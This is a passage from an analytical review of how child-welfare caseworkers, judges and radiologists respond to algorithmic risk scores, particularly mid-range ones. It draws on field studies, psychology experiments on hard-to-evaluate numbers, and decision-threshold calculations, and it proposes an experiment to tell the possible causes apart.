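An uncertain case can have any score, so this is not direct evidence about mid-range scores. Even though the county's staff did not follow the scores, harm fell most in the top fifth of the scale. Among children with a score of 20 whom staff had screened out, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and about 0.1 above with it (p = 0.070).

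Grimon and Mills also cannot rule out that seeing any score, whatever its value, would have helped by reminding staff to consider the family's history. For 11 percent of the children assigned to have a score, staff tried to open the tool and found it unavailable, and those children fared about as well as the control group. This suggests that trying to open the tool did not help by itself, but it doesn't show whether seeing a 12 had a different effect from seeing a 6.

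### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County let researchers separate the score that staff saw from the family's actual records. After the county launched its tool in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff saw some scores that were too low or too high, mostly by a small amount. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Their data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017 and exclude reports that the law required the county to investigate.

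The score meant something different in 2017, when the screen showed the higher of two models' scores, one predicting placement and the other predicting a new report. The county later dropped the second model because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect, as the Allegheny County Department of Human Services explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). A 13 in 2017 could therefore mean that a new report was fairly likely but placement was not.

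After the launch, the county still investigated about 45 percent of reports, but staff screened in more reports with the highest scores and fewer with low and moderate scores. Staff may have been responding to moderate scores, but investigations at those scores could also have fallen even if staff ignored the scores completely. If a child's placement score was 18 or more, the software marked the report as a "mandatory" screen-in, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to screen it out. The county seems to have investigated as many reports as its resources allowed, so investigating more high-scoring reports meant investigating fewer of the others.

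The faulty scores are more informative about the middle. Among reports shown with a score from 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60 percent when the score was too low, but only about 30 percent when it was correct or too high. Anyone relying on the score alone would have treated these reports alike. When investigators visited the families, they opened cases for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others, which suggests that staff had usually been right to worry.

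Staff could have done this without noticing a mistake. They could still see the correct records and had the details of the call, so someone who never looked at the score could have made the same choices. The result shows that other evidence strongly influenced decisions when the score was in the middle. Staff may have ignored the score, or they may have given it some weight and then overruled it when the records looked worse.

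Reports that should have been marked "mandatory" provide a stricter test. Staff screened in about the same share of these reports whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. Seeing a mid-range score instead of a high one apparently didn't affect their decisions.

That also makes it harder to explain why the share of these reports screened in rose from 58 percent before the launch to 71 percent after. If the mark had caused the whole rise, reports that lost it through the fault should have stayed closer to 58 percent. Perhaps the tool led staff to read family histories more carefully in general, as Grimon and Mills suspect happened in Colorado. De-Arteaga and colleagues know of no other change in policy or in the calls at that time, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule one out.

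Staff screened in around 30 percent of even the reports with the lowest displayed scores. At the high end, they screened in 66 percent of the reports marked "mandatory", but only 57 percent of those marked that way by mistake. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a later analysis of the same fault, found no evidence that experienced staff were better at compensating for the errors.

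### "Moderate" risk in court

The risk scores that Kentucky judges use when setting bail include a middle category, "moderate". Alex Albright studied these judges' decisions in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019). According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary of the results, the gap between black and white defendants' incarceration rates widened after the state introduced scores. They also report that judges in whiter counties followed the tool more often, and that judges overrode it more often for black defendants than for white ones when the risk was low or moderate.

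Kentucky judges got more guidance from "moderate" than a Douglas County caseworker got from a score of 12, because "moderate" came with a recommendation. Some judges followed the recommendation and others didn't, and whether they did was associated with the defendant's race. However, the summary of the Kentucky results combines low and moderate risk, so it doesn't show how much of the pattern came from the moderate category. Albright has since argued that the design of a recommendation can influence decisions separately from the risk it is meant to convey, which is why Haim and Vaithianathan tested the colours in their county.

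Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), on sentencing in Virginia, is even harder to apply to mid-range scores. Grimon and Mills class it among the studies that estimate effects at a cut-off by comparing people just above it with people just below it. This method works well for testing whether crossing the cut-off matters, but it gives little information about people whose scores are far from it, including those in the middle of the scale unless a cut-off falls there.

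Averages over many judges can also hide differences between them. Supporters of risk scores for bail and pretrial detention expected a sharp drop in incarceration, but researchers found a much smaller drop or none. De-Arteaga and colleagues report broad agreement that variation in how judges follow the tools is a large part of the reason. An average effect near zero for moderate-risk defendants could therefore mean that all judges ignore the label, or that it makes some more lenient and others stricter.

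Judges also don't always correct mistakes the way Allegheny County's staff did. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on errors in Maryland's sentencing recommendations, where judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences. In Allegheny County, staff most clearly overcame scores that were too low.

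### Why changes in the middle are hard to detect

Set side by side, the child-protection studies agree more about the top of the scale than about the middle.

| Study | Comparison | Low scores | Middle scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and colleagues | Randomised access | Little change | Grouped with low scores | More placements and services |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | Use or availability of the tool | Fewer screen-ins | Fewer screen-ins | Little change, except just past the line into red |
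| Grimon and Mills | Randomised access | Investigation rate about the same overall, but lower for Black children | Investigation rate about the same | Investigation rate about the same, largest fall in harm |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Before and after launch | Fewer screen-ins | Fewer screen-ins | More screen-ins |

One reason for the uneven evidence is that serious outcomes are rare in the middle. A common rule of thumb gives the number of children needed in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of size *d* in an outcome with rate *p*:

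$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

A trial can easily find "little change" below the top of the scale even when scores there matter just as much in relative terms. Suppose that access to a score reduces placements by a fifth across the scale. At the top, where the placement rate might be 40 percent, that is a change of 8 points, and a trial needs about 600 children in each group to detect it. In the middle, with a rate of 8 percent, the change is 1.6 points and each group needs about 4,600. That is roughly the whole sample of the Northampton County or the Colorado trial, and all of those children would need mid-range scores. Grimon and Mills had this problem with one test, which they could run only on children with scores of 16 to 20 because the others had too few earlier hospital visits.

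Rules and labels also make the comparison harder. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval to screen out the highest placement scores, and the western county coloured its top category red. Staff who act on the highest scores may therefore be responding to the rule or the colour as well as to the risk. Nobody in these studies gave staff an equally strong instruction about mid-range scores, so the studies can't show whether staff neglect those scores as such or simply act when told to.

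Screening decisions are much easier to study than placements because they are more common. If staff screen in 40 percent of reports, a trial could detect a change of 5 percentage points with about 1,500 reports in each group. Of the studies here, only Haim and Vaithianathan estimate the change in screen-ins for a medium category, but they could not randomise access to the score. Grimon and Mills did randomise it, and plotted investigation rates across the scale. The one change they report for part of the scale is that staff with access to the tool investigated far fewer Black children with below-median scores, at a rate close to that for other children with similar scores. But the agency had recorded only 170 children in the trial as Black, and a below-median group combines the lowest scores with some from the middle.

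## Why does a mid-range number get set aside?

There is probably more than one reason. A score of 12 doesn't clearly favour either of the actions open to a caseworker, and a caseworker with nothing to compare it with may not know whether it is high or low. Some staff may also take it to mean that the model produced no clear prediction. None of the field studies tested these explanations. But psychologists have run experiments on how people give and use uncertain numbers, and some of the results match what staff in Douglas County said. The right remedy depends on the cause. For example, a list of the reasons for a score would do little to help a caseworker who can't tell whether 12 is high.

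### Only two possible actions

Douglas County teams could not put off a decision, so a score was useful to them only if it helped them choose between screening in and screening out. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, give a mathematical model of this kind of choice. Their decision-maker picks either a safe action or a risky one, like a judge who can jail or release a defendant. In child welfare the safe action would be to investigate and the risky one to screen out. If a needless investigation costs $c_I$ and a missed case of harm costs $c_{II}$, staff should investigate whenever the chance of harm is above

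$$p^* = \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II}}$$

If missing a case of harm is four times as bad as a needless investigation, the threshold for investigating is 20 percent. A score changes the decision only if it moves the team's estimate across that threshold. A very high or very low score could do this for many teams, but a mid-range score will usually do it only for a team whose estimate was already close to 20 percent.

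One of the paper's examples shows how a mid-range score can still be useful. *H* is the evidence that only the person sees, and *M* is the evidence that only the machine has. Each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and harm occurs whenever they add up to 1 or more. Without the machine, the chance of harm is *H*, and the person investigates whenever *H* is above 0.2. If the person learns that *M* is 0.5, exactly in the middle, harm occurs only if *H* is at least 0.5. Someone with an *H* of 0.3 would have investigated without the score but should screen the case out after seeing it. The same is true for every *H* between 0.2 and 0.5, which is 30 percent of cases.

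Real evidence is messier than this example, but the example shows that a middle score can still be useful when a person has only two options. The score becomes worthless only if the person also has no rule for combining it with other evidence, and staff in Douglas County had no such rule.

McLaughlin and Spiess are mainly interested in a different effect, which is that people may pay a personal price for going against a recommendation and turning out to be wrong. If that price is $\Delta$, the threshold for someone whom the tool advises to play safe falls to

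$$\frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II} + \Delta}$$

Suppose a caseworker usually considers wrongly screening out a report four times as bad as a needless investigation, and so investigates when the estimated risk is above 20 percent. For a high-scoring report, the caseworker expects so much criticism for wrongly screening it out that the mistake feels nine times as bad, which lowers the threshold to 10 percent. The high score then makes an investigation more likely both by raising the estimated risk and by lowering the risk that staff will tolerate. A mid-range score doesn't lower the threshold in this way.

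The transcripts contain a little evidence of this. In one discussion that Eiermann and colleagues describe, caseworkers worried that, "because of the score", a supervisor might overturn their decision to screen out a report. The pressure can't have been very strong, though, since teams still screened out reports with a score of 19.

Teams in the western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied could order an informal assessment as a middle option, but they ordered one less often for medium-risk reports when they used the tool. The comparison is weak, but it does not support the idea that staff set aside mid-range scores mainly because they lack a middle option, or that adding one would be enough.

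### "Fifty-fifty" as "I don't know"

When surveys ask for the probability of something unlikely, such as dying from breast cancer, more people than expected answer 50 percent. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced the excess to open-ended questions, which ask people to supply their own number. Some people seem to write "50" to mean "fifty-fifty", in the sense of having no idea. In the paper's two studies, the excess disappeared when people saw a scale with explicit options.

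In a later study, *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and to explain what they meant by their answers. People who answered 50 percent were more likely than others to say that they didn't know, rather than that they had made a good estimate. Answers that meant "I don't know" were also less closely related to people's age and illnesses, so they were less informative about how long those people were likely to live.

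Bruine de Bruin and Carman then ran a much larger experiment, *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (2018), in which they asked 5,366 Dutch adults eighteen questions, mostly about health. They randomly gave each person either a box to type a number in or one of two versions of a line from 0 to 100 to click on. The plain line reduced the share of 50 percent answers by 10 percentage points, partly because it recorded two decimal places, so a click near the middle rarely counted as exactly 50. After rounding to whole numbers, the reduction was 4 points. People who scored lower on a numeracy test gave more 50s (11 percent of answers against 7). *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2000) had also found that less numerate people did this.

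*What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) compared people's answers with and without a visible scale. The results suggest that people who would have written 50 to mean "no idea" will pick almost any number when they see a scale, though they may still have no opinion.

All of these experiments studied people who give numbers, but the caseworkers were reading one. Someone who says "fifty-fifty" to mean "no idea" may well hear it that way too, which is plausible but not something these experiments show. The reaction to the score of 8 fits this explanation well, because a caseworker took the score as a match for the team's own doubt. The reaction to the 12 fits less well, because "I don't know what that means" expresses the caseworker's own confusion, not a belief that the model was uncertain. Neither score was 50, and the placement rate for the 8 was under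 5 percent, so the team must have read the dial as something like a line from "no" to "yes" with "don't know" in the middle.

If staff read a mid-range score as "not sure", they probably had a reason to discount it. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* reports eleven studies in which 4,806 people made forecasts after receiving advice. Participants thought less of advisors who said they were "not sure" than of confident ones. But they didn't think less of advisors for giving a numerical probability or a range, and when choosing between two advisors they tended to prefer the one who gave uncertain advice. So a caseworker who understands a score of 12 as a probability has no obvious reason to dislike it.

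### A number with nothing to compare it with

In other experiments, people gave little weight to a number when they could not tell whether it was good or bad. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and others saw only one, and all said how much they would pay.

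| What students saw | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Both dictionaries | $19 | $27 |
| One dictionary | $24 | $20 |

Students who saw both dictionaries paid more for the one with more entries. Those who saw only one couldn't tell whether 10,000 entries was a lot, but they could tell that a torn cover was a defect, so they judged by the cover. The price difference between the two groups who saw one dictionary was only suggestive by itself (p = 0.1), but the overall reversal in preference was clear.

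Hsee then tested whether people's difficulty in judging the number was responsible. In an experiment with 112 students and two imaginary job candidates, the students who saw only one candidate rated how good an idea they had of what each fact meant, from 1 ("I don't have any idea") to 4 ("I have a clear idea"). They gave 3.7 to a grade average from their own university and 2.1 to the number of programs a candidate had written in an unfamiliar computer language. As Hsee had predicted, students offered more to the experienced candidate when they saw both, and more to the one with better grades when they saw only one.

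An experiment with televisions suggests that people set aside a hard-to-judge number mainly when they have something easier to go by. Each television had one rating for picture clarity and another for its warranty. When students knew only that higher ratings were better, the television with the clearer picture did at least as well as the other, whether they saw one television or two. When they learned that the warranty rating was a number of months, students who saw a single television tended to go by the warranty instead.

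The same thing happens with percentages. In *Is 28% Good or Bad?*, Zikmund-Fisher, Fagerlin and Ubel (2004) asked members of the public to rate fertility clinics. When each person saw only one clinic, a clinic 15 minutes away with a 33 percent success rate got a higher rating than one 45 minutes away with a 40 percent rate (7.1 against 6.2). When people saw both, the more successful clinic got the higher rating (6.7 against 5.9). Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) review many other such reversals.

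This explanation fits the transcripts better than the others. "I don't know what that means" is almost the lowest answer on Hsee's scale. Teams also saw the score just after discussing things that anyone can evaluate, such as a child's injuries or whether there was food in the house. Hsee (1998) found that people who judge something in isolation often go by what is easy to evaluate rather than what is important. They valued a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware more highly than a set that contained the same 24 pieces plus seven more intact ones and a few broken ones.

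But Douglas County staff could compare the score with the range of 1 to 20 shown on the dial, and Hsee had found that stating the range can be enough to remove a reversal. In that experiment, 202 students priced two CD players that differed in how many discs they held and in sound distortion, which was 0.003 percent for one and 0.01 percent for the other. Students who saw only one player mostly ignored the distortion figure until Hsee told them that most players fell between 0.002 and 0.012 percent. They then offered more for the player with less distortion.

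Both of those values lie towards an end of the range, one a tenth of the way along and the other four-fifths. Knowing the range makes it obvious that 0.003 is near the best, but it would help much less with 0.007, which Hsee didn't test. A dial from 1 to 20 may also make a 1 or a 20 easy to judge but leave a 12 nearly as hard to judge as before. If so, the lack of a reference point would explain both why staff noticed the extremes and why they dismissed the middle.

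Staff might have had the same trouble with the placement rate. In the interviews reported in *Responses to provision of personalised cancer risk information*, members of the public saw their own ten-year risk of breast or colon cancer. One man was relieved by his figure and then asked, "is it a low number?" A woman was happy because hers was at the bottom of the scale. In the same paper, people's answers about what counts as a high risk ranged from 0.5 to 60 percent, and over half of them were unclear about why they had picked their figure. Caseworkers know more about foster care than most people know about cancer statistics, but someone who reads "7 percent" still needs to know what is usual for a reported child.

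### The percentage next to the dial

The Douglas County screen did include that comparison, in the chart beside the dial, but teams never discussed it. Eiermann and colleagues guess that staff either looked only at the dial or read the chart and saw little difference between the middle scores.

The dial can't explain the whole pattern, because it was just as prominent when the score was 20, and staff took that score seriously. But it could lead them to judge the risk by the score's position on the dial. A 12 is a little past the middle, so it looks like a moderate risk, although the chance of placement is probably below 10 percent. If the county had divided its scale by probability instead of rank, with twenty equal steps up to the 35 percent at the top, each step would be 1.75 percentage points, and a child with a 7 percent chance would score 4. A caseworker would be very unlikely to call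 that score neutral.

The other guess, that the rates in the middle were too similar to matter, assumes that staff read the chart, and the transcripts contain no evidence that they did. Staff could in principle have learned from experience that children scored 9 and 12 have similar outcomes, but the tool was new, and discussions ended before teams could know what happened to the family. Similar rates would also explain only part of their reaction. They are a good reason not to argue about whether a child should have a 10 or a 12, but a 12 is still meaningful because its rate is far below the rate for a 20. This is the only explanation that doesn't require staff to have misunderstood something, and whether they were then right to ignore the score depends on the decision threshold.

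Researchers could tell the two guesses apart by covering the screen after a discussion and asking staff what the percentage was. If staff can't remember seeing one, the rates on the chart can't have put them off.

### A score that comes after the decision

Teams in Douglas County opened the score when they had already discussed the report and usually knew what they wanted to do. Psychologists who study advice often set up their experiments in the same order. People make an estimate, receive someone else's, and then give a final answer. The usual measure of influence is the weight of advice:

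$$w = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it completely.

Suppose a team thinks a child has a 4 percent chance of placement, investigates when its estimate is above 10 percent, and gives the score a weight of 0.3. A score that stands for 8 percent moves the team's estimate to 5.2 percent, and the decision stays the same. A score that stands for 48 percent moves it to about 17 percent, and the team should investigate. The team gave both scores the same weight, but an observer would see only the high one change the decision.

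A mid-range score could have some influence on teams that had already made up their minds without changing their decisions. It also gives those teams little to discuss, because it neither confirms nor challenges what they decided. Even surprising scores often didn't change minds. One caseworker admitted to being surprised but said "it doesn't really actually change my mind necessarily".

The order does not explain the reaction to the score of 8, because that team was still undecided, and a late score should help undecided teams most. If the team had put the child's risk right at its threshold of 10 percent, a score that stood for 5 percent should have moved it towards screening out, even with a weight of only 0.3. But the score didn't help the team at all. A team that doesn't know what an 8 stands for can't give it any weight, whatever the order.

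There is little evidence on whether seeing the score before or after deliberating affects whether staff set aside mid-range scores. Staff in the unnamed Colorado county, who saw the score before they deliberated, wrote down mid-range scores about as often as extreme ones, but this doesn't show that they used the scores.

The way advice is presented can affect whether people take it, even when they already have a view. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) had people choose between their own forecast and an advisor's. In all but one of the studies, people were more likely to choose the advisor's forecast if it came with a confidence interval, which is a range of plausible values, though not every difference was statistically significant. Showing a model's uncertainty therefore does not necessarily make people trust it less. The score in Douglas County came without a confidence interval.

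### What would help under each explanation

The explanations disagree about remedies, and only some of them favour giving reasons.

| Explanation | List of reasons | New display | New workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only two actions | Helps if a reason tips the balance | Helps if it marks a threshold | Helps if teams agree on a threshold or can defer |
| Read as "don't know" | Helps | Helps if it shows what the model does know | Little effect |
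| Nothing to compare it with | Little effect | Helps if it adds a reference point | Helps if teams compare several reports |
| Dial hides the percentage | Little effect | Helps | Little effect |
| Score comes after the decision | Helps if a reason is new to the team | Little effect | Helps if the score comes earlier |
| Similar rates in the middle | No effect on the score's value | No effect | No effect |

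The case for giving reasons is strongest if staff take a mid-range score to be a guess. A list of the facts behind a score of 12 would show them that it has a basis. Reasons might also help a team that has already decided, but only if they include something the team missed in the roughly three minutes it spent on the family's history.

Reasons for a score help much less when someone can't judge the number. Knowing that two earlier reports raised a child's score doesn't tell a caseworker whether 12 is high enough to worry about. The reasons could even make things worse, because an earlier report is easier to evaluate than the score. The dictionary and television experiments suggest that the caseworker would then rely on the reports and ignore the score.

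If the problem is that the rates are too similar, presenting the score differently won't fix it. The county would need a model that distinguishes better between these children, perhaps by using the text of the allegation, which the current model leaves out.

The most likely cause seems to be that staff have no reference point for a mid-range score, and having to choose between two options makes this worse. Together, these problems explain all three recorded complaints about mid-range scores, including "useless", and why staff paid attention to the extremes. That favours changing the display and agreeing on a threshold before adding reasons. However, three remarks are limited evidence, and an agency shouldn't redesign its tool based on them.

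### An experiment to tell the causes apart

A good test would have caseworkers decide on old, anonymised reports of uncertain cases with low, middle and high scores. The researchers would need to measure how much the score influenced each decision, and asking caseworkers isn't reliable. They could instead use two models that predict equally well. Barreñada and colleagues showed that such models can give the same person quite different estimates, so for some reports one model might give a 7 and the other a 13. The researchers would randomly choose which score to show, without deceiving anyone. If caseworkers screen in the same share of reports whichever score they see, they are ignoring the score.

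The researchers could then change one thing at a time, again at random, and see whether the gap between the two groups grows:

- To test the two-way choice, they could let some staff postpone the decision for a day.
- To test the "don't know" reading, they could add a sentence saying that the model's percentages are as accurate for middle scores as for high ones, provided that this is true.
- To test for a missing reference point, they could put the average child's chance of placement beside the score.
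- To test the dial, they could make the percentage the largest thing on the screen and the score the smallest.
- To test the order, they could show some staff the score before they read the allegation.
- To test reasons, they could list the facts that raised or lowered the score most.

If none of these changes made a difference, the most likely explanation would be that the scores stand for similar rates. The researchers could test this with pairs of scores whose rates are further apart. They should also ask staff what they thought the number meant, using Hsee's scale from "I don't have any idea" to "I have a clear idea". If a reference point raised those ratings but didn't change decisions, that would suggest that staff understood the score and still found it unhelpful.

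One more comparison would show whether the position on the scale itself matters. Half of the staff could see a child's rank, such as 12, and the other half could see the same risk on a scale divided by probability, where it would be about 4. If staff use the 4 but dismiss the 12, they are reacting to the number's position in the middle of the scale, not to the rates. This comparison wouldn't show whether staff take a middle number to mean "don't know" or lack a reference point for judging it, because a 4 is both less like "fifty-fifty" and easier to judge. The added sentence and the added average are meant to separate those two explanations.

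Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. If staff screen in about 40 percent of reports, detecting a 10-percentage-point gap between two groups takes about 380 decisions in each. Testing whether a new display changes that gap by 10 points takes about four times that total, or roughly 3,100 decisions, all on reports with mid-range scores. At five reports per meeting, this would require more than 600 meetings, compared with the 52 that Douglas County filmed. About 155 caseworkers could instead review 20 reports each online, though repeated decisions by the same person would raise the number needed, and caseworkers wouldn't be discussing a real child with colleagues. A county without the resources for the online study could start by asking its staff what a score of 12 means.

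## When is it a mistake to ignore a mid-range score?

Ignoring a mid-range score is a mistake if weighing it properly would have changed the decision. That depends on how bad each kind of error is and on what the team already knew and believed. A team can also give a score too much weight. In a large experiment, radiologists did this with uncertain computer predictions, and their diagnoses got worse.

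### The decision threshold

McLaughlin and Spiess's threshold is the chance of harm at which investigating and screening out have the same expected cost. Let $p$ be the chance that a child will come to harm, $C_{FP}$ the cost of a needless investigation (a false positive) and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a missed case (a false negative). The expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ for investigating and $p\,C_{FN}$ for screening out, so investigating is better when $p$ is above $p^* = C_{FP}/(C_{FP}+C_{FN})$. If a missed case is 9 times as costly as a needless investigation, the threshold is 10 percent, and if it is 19 times as costly, the threshold is 5 percent. Only the ratio matters, so an agency doesn't have to assign a value to either error, but it must decide how many needless investigations it would accept to avoid one missed case.

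The same rule is often easier to use with odds, because a new piece of evidence multiplies them. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11. The team should investigate when the odds of harm are greater than $C_{FP}/C_{FN}$.

### What a score of 8 can change

Information is useful for a decision only if it can change the decision. If a team would investigate a report whatever its score, looking at the score can't improve that choice, however accurate the model is. The same is true if the law already requires an investigation.

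Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that 7 percent of all reported children come to harm, but only 3 percent of those who score 8. The base rate corresponds to odds of 0.07/0.93, or 0.075, and the score to odds of 0.03/0.97, or 0.031. Learning that a child scored 8 therefore multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{0.03/0.97}{0.07/0.93} \approx 0.41$$

A team has read the new allegation but not the family's records, and puts the chance of harm at 15 percent. The odds of harm are then 0.15/0.85, or 0.176. The score multiplies those odds by 0.41, which gives about 0.07, or a chance of about 7 percent. If the threshold for investigating is 10 percent, the team should investigate based on what it knew before seeing the score, but should screen the report out once it has seen it.

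The score would not change every team's decision:

| Team's estimate before the score | Estimate after a score of 8 | Decision with a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | Screen out either way |
| 12% | 5% | Changes to screen out |
| 15% | 7% | Changes to screen out |
| 20% | 9% | Changes to screen out |
| 30% | 15% | Investigate either way |

A score of 8 changes the decision for any team that starts between 10 and about 21 percent. These teams lean towards investigating but aren't sure, and they are the most likely to say that an 8 matches how they feel.

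If the score were 20 instead, and 35 percent of children with that score came to harm, it would multiply the odds of harm by about 7. The team that started at 15 percent should then raise its estimate to about 56 percent. But that team was going to investigate anyway, so the 20 has no value for this decision, even though it is much stronger evidence than the 8, which does have some value. A 20 would matter to a team that started between about 1.5 and 10 percent and was about to screen the report out.

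We can also calculate how much the 8 matters. Once the team knows the score, the chance of harm in a report like this one is about 7 percent, so investigating 100 such reports means about 93 needless investigations. Screening them all out means missing about 7 children, which is as bad as 63 needless investigations if each miss is as bad as nine. If the team ignores the score and investigates them all, the result is therefore worse by the equivalent of about 30 needless investigations.

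Many people will find it hard to accept missing seven children to spare 93 families an investigation. Someone who would rather investigate all 100 is consistently applying a ratio higher than 9 to 1. With a ratio of 19 to 1, the threshold is 5 percent, and the team should investigate both before and after seeing the 8. Arithmetic can't determine the ratio, so somebody has to choose one before the team can know whether to ignore an 8.

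The example makes no separate adjustment for noise in the score, and it needs none if the 3 percent is the observed rate among children who received an 8. Barreñada and colleagues found that equally good models can give the same person very different estimates, so some children who score 8 would have scored 5 or 13 on another model. The 3 percent already includes those children. The noisier a model is, the closer the outcome rate for each score will be to the base rate, and the less each score will change the odds.

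### When the same score should change nothing

Suppose instead that 7 percent of the children who score 8 come to harm, the same as the base rate. The score then really is neutral. It multiplies the odds by 1, so the team should keep its estimate at 15 percent.

The neutral score, meaning the one that matches the base rate, is usually not in the exact middle of the scale. Risk rises steeply towards the top, so a few children at very high risk pull the average up, and most children are below it. On a scale like the two in Colorado, the neutral score is probably somewhat above the middle, and an 8 or a 9 is mild evidence that a child's risk is below average. So the Douglas County caseworker who called a 12 "a very neutral number" may have been roughly right, but the caseworker who thought an 8 matched the team's doubt was probably wrong.

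A team should also leave its estimate unchanged if it has already taken account of the records behind the score. Grimon and Mills report that staff in the county they studied could look up nearly all the information the model used, both before and during the trial. The model only summarised it. If a team has read a family's history, found it reassuring, and therefore lowered its estimate to 15 percent, multiplying by 0.41 would count the same history twice.

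The correct multiplier depends on what the team already knows:

$$\frac{P(\text{score of 8} \mid \text{harm, and what the team knows})}{P(\text{score of 8} \mid \text{no harm, and what the team knows})}$$

If the team has read all the records and weighed them correctly, it could have predicted the score, and this ratio is 1. If the team knows only the allegation, and the allegation is unrelated to the records both among children who come to harm and among those who don't, the ratio is 0.41. Most real teams are somewhere in between. In the example, the ratio has to be below 0.63 to bring the team's estimate under the 10 percent threshold. If the team had already taken into account half of the evidence in the records (measured on a logarithmic scale), the ratio would be 0.64 and the new estimate just over 10 percent, so the team should still investigate.

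However, a team that has read the records may still weigh them wrongly. Douglas County teams spent about three minutes on a family's history, while the developers fitted their model to more than 150,000 rows of past data. A team might look at two old reports and conclude that the family's history doubles the odds of harm, when children with similar histories come to harm less often than average. That team should replace its own factor of 2 with 0.41, rather than multiply its existing estimate by 0.41. This lowers the estimate from 15 percent to about 3.5 percent, a bigger change than the score made for the team that hadn't read the records.

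Some Douglas County caseworkers already had a rough way to tell these cases apart: they guessed the score before they opened it. If a team guesses 8 and sees a mid-range score of 8, the match suggests that its assessment of the family's history is close to the model's, and it can move on. If the team guesses 14 and the score is 8, it has probably overestimated the risk in the family's history and should lower its estimate.

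### Risk and the benefit of investigating

The calculation so far assumes that an investigation always prevents harm that would otherwise have happened. Investigations often fail to prevent it, and Grimon and Mills think staff in their trial chose families partly by how much a visit would help.

Let $K$ be the cost of an investigation, $H$ the harm to the child, and $e$ the share of that harm that an investigation would prevent. Investigating is worthwhile when the expected benefit, $p \times e \times H$, is greater than $K$, so the threshold becomes

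$$p^* = \frac{K}{e\,H}$$

If the harm is ten times as bad as the cost of an investigation and an investigation always prevents it, the threshold is 10 percent, as before. If an investigation prevents half the harm, the threshold doubles to 20 percent. If it prevents a fifth, the threshold is 50 percent, which is higher than the chance of placement for any score on either Colorado scale.

An agency that goes by risk alone can send its investigator to the wrong family. A child with a score of 20 might have a 35 percent chance of harm but belong to a family that an investigator visited last month. If another visit would prevent only a tenth of the harm, its expected benefit is about a third of its cost. A child with a mid-range score and a 12 percent chance of harm may be in danger that nobody has looked into. If a visit would prevent nine-tenths of that harm, its expected benefit is slightly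 more than its cost.

Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest predicted risk. Even with assumptions that favoured the model, this rule would have done no better than staff who had access to the tool, unless investigations are much more effective than seems realistic.

It is harder still to tell whether ignoring a score is a mistake because the Colorado models estimate the chance of placement in foster care under the agencies' usual practice. A low rate for some group of children could mean that they were never in much danger, or that earlier investigations and services kept them safe. If investigations and services kept them safe, an agency that stopped investigating because of the low rate would remove the protection that kept it low. A placement rate of 3 percent is therefore useful evidence about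 a child, but staff can't compare it directly with a threshold for harm.

### When uncertain predictions get too much weight

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested what professionals do with computed probabilities. They recruited 227 radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford University's hospitals. The probabilities came from CheXpert, a 2019 neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each of several conditions.

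The radiologists always had the X-ray. Depending on the condition, they also had the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Most of them (159) assessed 60 patients once each, 15 in each condition. Another 33 assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget their earlier answers. The remaining 35 assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. For each possible finding, the radiologists gave the probability that it was present and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

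Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used a panel of five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital as the standard. A finding counted as present if the panel's average estimate of its probability was above 50 percent. The main results are for cloudy areas in the lungs and for abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest, two broad findings that were present 14.7 percent of the time by this standard.

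The AI ranked patients better than 78 percent of the radiologists did, with an AUC of 0.85. The radiologists took its predictions into account when they saw them, and the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18 percent. But on average they got no closer to the panel's answers. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4 percent.

The average combines two opposite effects. Seeing the AI's probability made radiologists more accurate when it was below 20 percent, but less accurate when it was between 20 and 60 percent, and in that range they also made more wrong treatment decisions. The effect also depended on the radiologists' own confidence. The AI helped when they were unsure, and did harm when they had been confident that the patient didn't have the condition.

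The AI helped when it was confident and hurt when it was uncertain, as people often summarise this result, but the evidence about confident predictions comes almost entirely from low probabilities. The AI rarely gave probabilities above 80 percent, so the experiment can't show whether a confident "yes" helps as much as a confident "no".

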